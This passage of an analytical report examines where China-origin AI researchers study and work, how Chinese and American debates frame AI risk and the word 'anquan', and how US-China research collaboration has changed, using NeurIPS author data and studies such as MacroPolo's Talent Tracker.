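# Chinese AI researchers: where they work, what they think of AI risk, and what it means for international agreements

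## Who counts as a Chinese AI researcher, and why do their views matter?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers who studied in China do a large share of the work in both. Some build models for companies in California or teach at American universities, while others work in Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou. Their opinions about the dangers of AI now interest diplomats as well as scientists, because the two governments have begun to talk about them. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the American think tank SCSP (2026), reports that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

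Beliefs about China also shape the American argument over how fast to develop AI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so nobody can. The claim that China won't slow down is a claim about what people there want. Scientists are among the few people in China whose opinions outsiders can examine in any detail, since they publish papers, answer surveys and sign public statements.

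Chinese researchers' opinions may also carry weight at home. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that senior academics in China sit on government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, who compete with technology executives for attention. SCSP is more doubtful, and considers the scientists who worry about the most capable models much less powerful than the security and industrial ministries.

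### Three groups under one label

"Chinese AI researcher" can mean someone who left China, someone who left and came back, or someone who never left. In this report, a *China-origin researcher* is a person whose first degree comes from a university in China. A *China-based researcher* works or studies at an institution in China, regardless of their earlier career. A *returnee* is a China-origin researcher who studied or worked abroad and then went back.

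Many China-origin researchers have made their careers in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Sheehan calls the American industry "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent" in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

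Yang Zhilin is a typical returnee. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, in 2023.

The clearest example of researchers who never left China is at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled American competitors in January 2025. In the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Of those with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

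Commentators often treat these groups as one. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, for instance, credits the January 2025 model to a team "entirely educated in China". Johnston and Zegart's earlier count of the researchers on DeepSeek's first five papers found that 55.2 percent had purely Chinese careers, so more than two in five had spent some time at an institution elsewhere. The difference matters for international agreements because returnees are the most likely to have both American contacts and an advisory role in Beijing. A China-origin professor at Stanford has American colleagues but no seat on an advisory committee in Beijing, while a DeepSeek engineer who has never worked abroad may know American research only from papers.

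### Why studies use the first degree, and whom it misplaces

Few researchers publish their citizenship or place of birth, but most list their degrees. Career studies therefore treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin, which Sheehan and Zhuang call "a rough proxy". The main source of such data is MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It samples papers from NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff use LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages to record each author's undergraduate and graduate universities, current employer, and the country where that employer has its headquarters.

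The proxy misclassifies some people in predictable ways. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan counts as American. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) acknowledges this and uses high school location when it is known, which catches some of these cases. MacroPolo also left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not find their undergraduate records, so the study undercounts people who never left China. The proxy also counts some people as Chinese who are citizens of other countries, such as a Malaysian who studied at Tsinghua or a naturalized American who left Beijing at twenty-two and has not lived there since.

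MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China but lists Taiwan separately, which affects who counts as China-origin. Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, was born in Shanghai, spent some thirty years at American universities and moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He would ordinarily be considered a returnee, but a strict reading of the rule would not count him as China-origin because he took his first degree in Taiwan.

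Employers are also hard to assign to a country. The 2019 study used the location of the employer's headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang also go by headquarters, so a researcher "at a US institution" may work outside the United States. News coverage can also describe the measures imprecisely. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 "began their careers in China", up from 29 percent in 2019, but the 2019 figure is the share who earned their first degrees there.

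Opinion surveys also group researchers by the country of their undergraduate degree. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) does this when it compares machine-learning researchers' views on AI policy. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which reports other answers from the same 2019 survey, shows that only 21 of the 524 respondents were known to live in China. The "China" group in such a survey may therefore consist largely of people who had left the country.

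### What "AI risk" covers

People who say they worry about AI can mean very different things. Four kinds of risk come up repeatedly in the Chinese and American debates.

**Accidents and loss of control.** An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. The mild cases are ordinary faults, such as a medical program that gives bad advice. The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Loss of control is mainly a concern about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

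In cases of **misuse**, the system works as designed, but a person uses it to break into computers, run a fraud or develop a biological weapon. Models that anyone can download pose a special problem because the developer cannot withdraw them later. An influential standards body released the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in that version about the abuse of open models and about loss of control.

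In **military use**, a government causes the harm on purpose or by accident during a crisis. The debate includes the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and fire on targets without further human action. The Chinese military calls building AI into its forces and command *intelligentization*, which has been a formal objective since 2019.

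In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. According to SCSP, he began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to inflame social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. Beijing meanwhile rejected American calls to slow AI development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

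Democracies worry about faked videos too, but one aim of AI policy in China is to keep the ruling party in power. SCSP therefore describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the Chinese outlook bluntly, saying that if an AI went rogue, the authorities could pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. That is a journalist's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the official framework, which treats loss of control as a serious risk.

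A finding of "shared concern" depends on which concerns a study counts. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, reading them in the original languages, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But one of the strongest matches was on limited transparency for users, and two countries can agree about that without agreeing that AI might escape human control.

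### One word for safety and security

Language adds a further difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, the computer scientist Zhao (2026) borrows a distinction in which safety is about harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security is about harm that the surroundings do to the system. For example, a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian in the rain has a safety problem, while one that a hacker can take over has a security problem, which may lead to a safety problem as well.

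In Zhao's best example, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. The usual Chinese translations of the two names are identical, so the change is lost. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), which already refers to guarding and protection, but would keep the titles of existing laws and standards unchanged.

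Sheehan points out that in politics the word can also refer to "content security", meaning control over what a model will say on sensitive political subjects.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and translators render it inconsistently. In CSET's English version of a draft AI law written by Chinese scholars, Article 4 ends by saying that the state "assures the safety of AI", and a translator's note explains that the word could equally mean security. AGORA, a database also developed by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has a version in which the state "assures the safety and security of AI". In the first version, the state promises to keep AI from hurting people, while in the second it might also be promising to protect AI systems from attackers, or the country from whatever those systems produce. Official translations are inconsistent too, and the English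 text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* moves from "safety risks" to "safety and security risks" within a few lines.

As a result, analysts can reach opposite conclusions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that included a system for testing models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Colville notes that ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to standards that China's internet regulator released three months later. Those standards list 31 "safety" risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville shows that the same companies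 work with both meanings of the word, but it is harder to say which one they had in mind when they signed the pledge.

Context sometimes makes the meaning clear. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase came after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with online content, so Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public and not politically awkward chatbots. Where the context is unclear, he writes "safety/security".

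The word "control" is also ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", in China Daily's wording. At the same meeting he called for "autonomously controllable" AI, in CSET's translation, by which he meant that China should master advanced chips and basic software at home. Xi was clearer at the World AI Conference in 2026, where he spoke of AI and "loss of control" (失控) together, apparently for the first time. But analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* caution that he may not have meant the problem that concerns Western safety researchers, which is that AI systems' goals could diverge from those of their makers.

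### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In *Track 1*, officials meet officials, as they did in Geneva in 2024 and will in the dialogue the White House announced in 2026. *Track 2* involves only people outside government, as in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements. *Track 1.5* includes both officials and outsiders. Scientists can speak freely in Track 2, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. The work can also be slow. Tsinghua's CISS, a security studies center, has held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI with Brookings since 2019, and the two sides have produced three research reports on terminology alone.

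### From shared worries to an agreement

One reason for optimism about a safety agreement between Washington and Beijing is that many leading researchers from China have studied or worked in the United States and know American scientists as teachers, co-authors and former colleagues. They also seem to worry about some of the same dangers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". If Chinese scientists hold these views and their government listens to them, the two countries may have an *epistemic community*, a cross-border network of experts whose shared beliefs influence what governments do. Such a network could help leaders on both sides recognize a common threat, which Sheehan regards as a precondition for even narrow technical cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent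 accidental nuclear detonations while they were Cold War enemies, and Siddiqui and colleagues argue that this kind of cooperation usually starts with sustained dialogue.

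## Where do leading Chinese AI researchers study and work?

In 2019, most leading AI researchers with a first degree from China worked in the United States. By 2025, about two-thirds of such researchers worked in China. The change came mostly from younger researchers who stayed in China, and much less from people leaving American jobs.

The evidence comes from repeated counts of NeurIPS authors and one study that followed the same 100 people for six years. Conference data provide poor coverage of the companies that build frontier models, but author lists from DeepSeek and a few American laboratories add some detail.

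### The Talent Tracker in 2019 and 2022

MacroPolo launched its Global AI Talent Tracker in June 2020. The Paulson Institute (2020) credits the work to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, who drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and looked up the education and current employer of all 675 authors. MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of the field because the conference rejects about four papers in five. The sample includes graduate students, so "working" in America can also mean studying for a doctorate there.

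China was already the largest source of these researchers. About 29 percent of the authors had earned their first degree there, compared with 20 percent in the United States and 17 percent in Europe. But 59 percent of authors were at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones. Among authors from China, 56 percent were in the United States and about a third in China.

Most of those who left had gone abroad for graduate school. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 88 percent of the China-origin authors who had finished graduate studies in the United States were still working there, and 10 percent had returned to China. About 27 percent of the researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, nearly as many as the 31 percent with an American one. MacroPolo calculated that if all the China-origin researchers in the United States went home, China's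 number of top researchers would more than double.

MacroPolo repeated the analysis with 867 authors of 186 papers from NeurIPS 2022. By then 47 percent of the authors were China-origin. The share of authors working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions had fallen from 59 to 42 percent. According to the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024), top researchers of all nationalities had become less likely to work outside the country of their first degree.

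American institutions remained at least as dependent on China for talent over those three years. Researchers from the United States and China together made up 58 percent of the top talent at those institutions in 2019 and 75 percent in 2022. The United States also kept a large lead among researchers whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation, whom MacroPolo considers the top 2 percent of the field. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls the United States "far and away the leading destination" for them.

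These figures come from samples, so they are approximate. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, about what 186 independent draws would produce. A sample of 867 independent draws would have a margin closer to three points, but the wider margin is safer because co-authors often come from the same laboratory, so 867 authors provide less information than 867 independently chosen ones would. Even with a seven-point margin, chance can't explain a rise from 11 to 28 percent.

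### What happened to the researchers already in America

The Tracker compares different people in different years, so it can't show whether anyone moved. A fall in the American share could mean that Chinese researchers were leaving the United States in large numbers, that they had stopped coming, or that more people in China were publishing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires following the same people over time.

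In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample and identified the 100 researchers who had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. They looked up each person's current position with the same methods as the original study. If someone had two employers, they used the one under which the person published new research. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

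A hundred people is a small sample. If they are a random draw from a larger population of similar researchers, the 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson method) is 79 to 92 percent for the 87 percent figure, and about 6 to 17 percent for the share who went to China, which was ten in the sample. The true ranges are probably a little wider because the original study sampled whole papers rather than individual researchers. Still, it is very unlikely that a third or more of that population had left.

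The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. Twenty-nine percent of 675 is about 196 people, and 56 percent of 196 is about 110, not 100. Sheehan and Zhuang do not explain the gap, but the most likely reason is missing records. MacroPolo had trouble finding some authors' undergraduate degrees in its earlier work, and if it calculated the percentages only from authors whose degrees it knew, a base of roughly 610 to 630 people would yield 100. The gap does not change the conclusion. Even if ten more people belonged in the group and all of them had left the United States, 79 percent of the group would have stayed.

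Many of the 87 had changed jobs without changing countries, usually by moving from a university to a company. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors at American universities, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees worked at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Three of the 87 had founded startups in the United States.

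Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of the country's top universities.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI was one of the two founders. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. He completed his doctorate in 2019, in four years instead of the usual six or so. By then he had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), but he returned to China. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, later recalled that Yang expected to regret it all his life if he never tried to start a company.

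Sheehan and Zhuang date Yang's return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot, while The Straits Times reports that he returned right after his doctorate. If the earlier date is right, he returned when China offered far fewer chances to do leading research than it does now. Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups build products on its Kimi models. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which reviewers ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

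### The counts for 2025

MacroPolo has closed, but two other groups have since studied NeurIPS 2025 authors. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) copied MacroPolo's method with a larger sample of 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma, who had worked on the original Tracker at MacroPolo, used a different method in a study with Binyi Yang for Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that they started from all 25,677 authors and used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. They could trace more than 10,000 people from first degree to current employer.

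Both groups found that the share of authors working in China had overtaken the share working in the United States. In The Economist's sample, 37 percent worked at Chinese organizations and 32 percent at American ones. Ma and Yang's figures were 40.6 and 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The share of authors with a first degree from China was 51 percent in The Economist's sample and 57 percent in Ma and Yang's.

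The gap between the two may arise because Ma and Yang's figures cover only the roughly 40 percent of authors with complete profile histories, who may differ from the rest. The 2022 baselines also differ. Ma and Yang give the United States 46 percent of top researchers and China 27 percent, whereas MacroPolo gives them 42 and 28 percent. Comparing MacroPolo's 2022 figures with Ma and Yang's for 2025 would therefore understate the American decline by about four points. Comparisons are safer within a single series, and in both series China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025.

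The leading institutions have changed as well. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most NeurIPS 2025 authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Four percent of all authors were undergraduates at Tsinghua, compared with 1 percent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the top American university on the list. In Ma and Yang's ranking of workplaces, Peking University was first, Tsinghua second, and KAIST in South Korea third, whereas Google had ranked first in 2022.

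Google's fall in that ranking does not necessarily mean that it lost researchers. The Economist notes that American talent is concentrating in laboratories that publish little, while Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly also tend to publish their methods. A count of conference papers is therefore a good guide to academic research but a weaker guide to who is building frontier models. It probably makes China's position look somewhat stronger than it is.

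### Why most stayed and a smaller share now comes

Newspapers reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers were staying in America, and the following September that they were staying in China. Both reports are true. The first describes a stock, the number of people in a place at a given time, such as the China-origin researchers who already had positions in the United States in 2019. The second describes a flow, the number who arrive or leave over a period, such as the new Tsinghua graduates who choose each year between Stanford and a laboratory in Beijing.

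The existing group of researchers has changed slowly. It lost 13 of 100 people in six years, or a little over 2 percent a year, which new arrivals can easily replace. New graduates' choices have changed much faster. The Economist found that about a third of the authors with a Chinese first degree were in China in 2019, rising to 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. Around three-fifths now also do their graduate studies in China, City AM reports from the same data.

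Multiplying these shares shows where the growth came from. The first two rows of the table below use figures from MacroPolo and The Economist, and the last two are calculated from them.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of that group now in China | about 33% | 58% | 68% |
| China-origin and in China, as a share of all authors | about 10% | about 27% | about 35% |
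| China-origin and abroad, as a share of all authors | about 19% | about 20% | about 16% |

The share of China-origin authors working in China more than tripled, while the share working abroad fell only slightly. If the growth in China had come mainly from researchers returning home, the share working abroad would have fallen much further.

NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so a smaller share can still mean more people. China-origin researchers at American institutions made up about 16 percent of all authors in 2019 and about 11 percent in 2025. That was at most 900 people in 2019, judging by the number of authors per paper in MacroPolo's sample, and nearly 2,900 in 2025. These rough estimates combine several sources, but they suggest that the number of leading Chinese researchers in America roughly tripled. A smaller share of China's top graduates now goes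 to the United States, but conference data don't show that fewer people do, because they don't measure how many arrive each year.

Ma and Yang attribute the shift to the number of job openings in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. Sheehan gives more weight to where people can do the best research. He says in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that by 2025 there were many opportunities to do it in China, whereas five or ten years earlier people had to come to the United States.

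China has been much less successful at attracting researchers from elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's research workforce is growing because the country educates a very large number of people and keeps more of them.

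Returns to China are also rising, though from a low level. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers who go back. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. A doctoral student at the University of Texas gave KrASIA a similar estimate, saying that about 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay and 30 percent go back.

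The Economist's return rate of 28 percent is higher than the 10 in 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang found, but the two figures cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already at American institutions in 2019, many of whom have since become professors or senior engineers. The Economist's figure covers everyone who published in 2025 after graduate study in any foreign country, including people who finished a year or two earlier and graduates of British or Singaporean universities. Younger researchers may well be leaving at a higher rate than their predecessors did. Nobody has yet followed the people who arrived after 2019 in the same way, so the 87 percent figure is not a forecast for them.

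### Chinese staff at American laboratories

The companies that build the most capable American models do not publish staff lists, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and credits. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were from China, according to a memo described by The Star. According to a longer leaked list, half of the laboratory's staff were Chinese.

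The Economist checked the backgrounds of 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share among researchers is probably higher, because the list includes marketing, design and management staff. The difference from Meta is also hard to interpret, because the Meta figures count people by where they come from, while the OpenAI figure counts degrees and misses anyone who left China before university.

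About 35 percent of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, about the same share as earned it in the United States. Ma and Yang also found that the Chinese share of AI researchers in the United States had risen four percentage points since 2022. So American laboratories rely on Chinese researchers at least as much as before, even though they now recruit a smaller share of the researchers China produces.

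### Who works at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most closely studied Chinese AI laboratory because it publishes long papers that credit nearly everyone involved. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public research catalog whose author profiles list each person's publications and the institutions named on them.

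Of these, 49 had listed an American institution at some point. Thirty-one of them spent a single year in the United States, nine spent two to four years, and nine spent five years or more. More of the authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization with many institutes, than to any university. Peking University and Tsinghua came next.

The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two papers and raised the number of authors to 356. Just over half of those with known affiliations had still spent their whole careers in China. Eighty, or about 30 percent, had an American affiliation, up from 24 percent a year earlier. This group was also the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

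DeepSeek's author list can't show how many Chinese researchers America keeps. To appear on it, a person generally has to work for or with a company in Hangzhou, so a high rate of return to China is almost guaranteed. Someone who studied at Stanford and then joined Google would appear on Google's papers instead. Zegart and Johnston nevertheless conclude from the list that American institutions are training people who then leave. The trade press has repeated the point, with Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, writing of China reclaiming talent that had spent years in American institutions. The right way to measure retention is to start with people in America and track where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that 87 percent had stayed.

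A second weakness of the data is that many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. Two prominent AI researchers, for example, are both called Yao Shunyu. One left Anthropic for Google, and the other left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. A catalog that merges two such people will list their jobs as one person's career.

This has probably happened in the DeepSeek study. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Houston, the drug company Pfizer and a charity for babies and toddlers. It also records Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in Hangzhou. Such mistakes add false foreign ties and inflate citation counts. OpenAlex can also miss real foreign ties, since a person who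 took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would seem never to have left China.

The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree, but this is hard to compare with the Hoover figures. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1, while Zegart and Johnston studied 31 people who had worked on all five papers. They found that half of those with known affiliations had spent part of their careers abroad. Some of that time may have been internships or research visits, which don't lead to a degree, and some may have been spent by other people with the same names. Most of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have trained in China, and fewer seem to have substantial experience in the United States than the Hoover study suggests.

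DeepSeek may not be unusual in this respect. If three-fifths of China-origin NeurIPS authors stay in China for graduate school, at most two-fifths go abroad, and about 28 percent of those return. Returnees with a foreign graduate degree would then make up about 11 percent of all China-origin authors, and roughly one in six of those now working in China. The estimate excludes people who only visited a foreign laboratory, but it means that a large majority of leading researchers in China have never been students in the United States, so their contact with American scientists has to come about in other ways.

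## What still links the two research communities, and what is pulling them apart?

Researchers in China who have never studied in the United States can still get to know American scientists by writing papers with them, meeting them at conferences and working on the same models. Researchers in the two countries write more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries. But joint papers make up a small share of what Chinese researchers publish, and that share has probably fallen. American security measures have made contact harder since 2018, and in March 2026 two leading Chinese scientific bodies turned against NeurIPS after a dispute over sanctions.

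### How many papers do they write together?

The best recent count is in WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, from January 2026. The journalist Will Knight used an AI coding tool to search the author lists of all 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 for American and Chinese institutions. He found both on 141 papers, or 2.7 percent, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0 percent, in 2024. Knight calls the level of collaboration fairly constant. That is true of the number of joint papers, but it grew by only 5 percent while the conference grew by 18 percent.

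Knight checked many of the results by hand, but this kind of search misses a joint paper if it doesn't recognize an institution's name, and it may count one author with posts in both countries as a collaboration. The figure of 141 is therefore a rough estimate.

Larger databases show many more joint papers. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites Georgetown University data showing more than 46,000 in a decade. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counts 9,660 in a single year, five times the number in 2010.

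These totals can't all measure the same thing. In *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, published by the US government's science statistics agency, Boothby and Schneider counted 12,642 American AI papers in 2022, of which 39 percent, or about 4,900, had a co-author in another country. Stanford's figure for China alone is nearly twice that, so the definition of an AI paper must differ greatly between the two sources. Following one database over time is safer than comparing totals from several.

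The United States and China are the most frequent partners in AI research in both the Georgetown and Stanford data, and in a count since 2018 by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow new papers. According to The Star, alphaXiv also found at least 92 prominent papers on which Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organizations, more than for any other company, and at least 28 for Meta. Microsoft has long run laboratories in China, so some of its joint papers may have been written by people in the same city.

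### How the denominator changes the answer

WIRED's 2.7 percent is a share of all NeurIPS papers, including those by Europeans, Koreans and others. Joint papers are a larger share of each country's own papers. WIRED doesn't give national totals, but The Economist's author counts suggest that each country contributed to between 35 and 50 percent of the papers. If so, joint papers make up 5 to 8 percent of each country's work at the conference.

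Outside the top conferences, China publishes far more AI papers than the United States. Boothby and Schneider counted 42,524 Chinese AI papers in 2022, more than three times the American number. A thousand joint papers would be about 8 percent of American output but just over 2 percent of China's.

The trend can even run in opposite directions for the two countries. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers about half a million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. The number of papers written jointly by US and Chinese researchers rose steadily, and so did their share of all American AI papers. Their share of Chinese AI papers slipped slightly after 2017 because China's total grew faster, which suggests that the United States was becoming more dependent on the partnership while China was becoming slightly less so. *New report shows China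 dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes the same imbalance in 2024 data from the company Digital Science. China was the top AI research partner of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but needed less collaboration in return than any of them.

Boothby and Schneider found that the proportion of Chinese AI papers with any foreign co-author peaked at 23 percent in 2015 and had dropped to 16 percent by 2022. Politics doesn't fully explain the decline, which began three years before the American visa limits of 2018. A simpler explanation for the early part is that researchers in Beijing or Shanghai had many more potential partners at home. Between 2017 and 2022, 41 percent of Chinese AI papers had co-authors from two or more Chinese institutions, a higher rate of domestic collaboration than in any of the other five largest producers.

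Politics probably matters more after 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped collaboration in 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and described the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that countries are now forming two clusters, one around the US and one around China. The pandemic closed borders soon after that peak, so its effects are hard to separate from those of government policy.

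*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers only leading conferences, with 106,622 papers from 13 of them. Between 2020 and 2024, work between the United States and China made up about 12.4 percent of international collaboration, the largest share of any pair of countries. In machine learning the share was only about 8 percent, and international collaboration of every kind fell sharply. Li and colleagues suspect worsening relations between the two governments caused the fall. Missing data could also explain it, because the paper shows company involvement in machine-learning papers dropping to 11 percent in the same period, even though companies were investing heavily in the subject.

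| Joint US-China work as a share of | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NeurIPS papers | 2024 | 3.0% | WIRED |
| All NeurIPS papers | 2025 | 2.7% | WIRED |
| Each country's own NeurIPS papers | 2025 | 5–8% | Estimate from WIRED and The Economist |
| All international collaboration at 13 top conferences | 2020–2024 | about 12.4% | Li and colleagues |
| The same, machine learning only | 2020–2024 | about 8% | Li and colleagues |

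Co-authorship also responds slowly to events. A NeurIPS spokesperson, Katherine Gorman, told WIRED that students and their advisors often keep working together long after the student leaves the university. Some of the joint papers of 2025 therefore come from partnerships that began years earlier, when a larger share of China's best graduates went to America for a doctorate. If fewer of these partnerships begin now, the effect on the number of joint papers may not appear until the 2030s.

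### Shared models and methods

The two communities also use each other's work without meeting. WIRED searched the NeurIPS 2025 papers for a few well-known technologies. Llama, Meta's family of open models, was a key element in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Qwen, a similar family from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organizations. The transformer, the Google network design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 292 of the Chinese papers, but it is now so common that its use is weak evidence of ties to America.

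Commercial use of Chinese models is much larger. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Sheehan and Zhuang found that American startups often choose Chinese models because these models perform well for the price and because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed.

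Open models let scientists in both countries examine the same system. A researcher in California can test Qwen for dangerous behavior without asking Alibaba for permission, and a researcher in Beijing can do the same with Llama. This spreads technical knowledge, but it does very little to build the personal trust that scientists might need to discuss a sensitive safety problem, because they can download a model without ever meeting the people who built it.

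Direct collaboration seems to produce better, or at least more cited, research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) bases its conclusion on a comparison of joint work with the work each country does without the other. Zhou and colleagues found that AI papers with authors from more than one country had 24 percent higher odds of being among the most cited, after allowing for team size, subfield and several other factors. Strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily, so collaboration may account for only part of the difference.

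### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

Researchers without foreign degrees are most likely to meet colleagues from abroad at conferences. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, KrASIA reports, and at least one company's recruiters there spoke both English and Chinese. The events of March 2026 were therefore more serious than an argument over paperwork.

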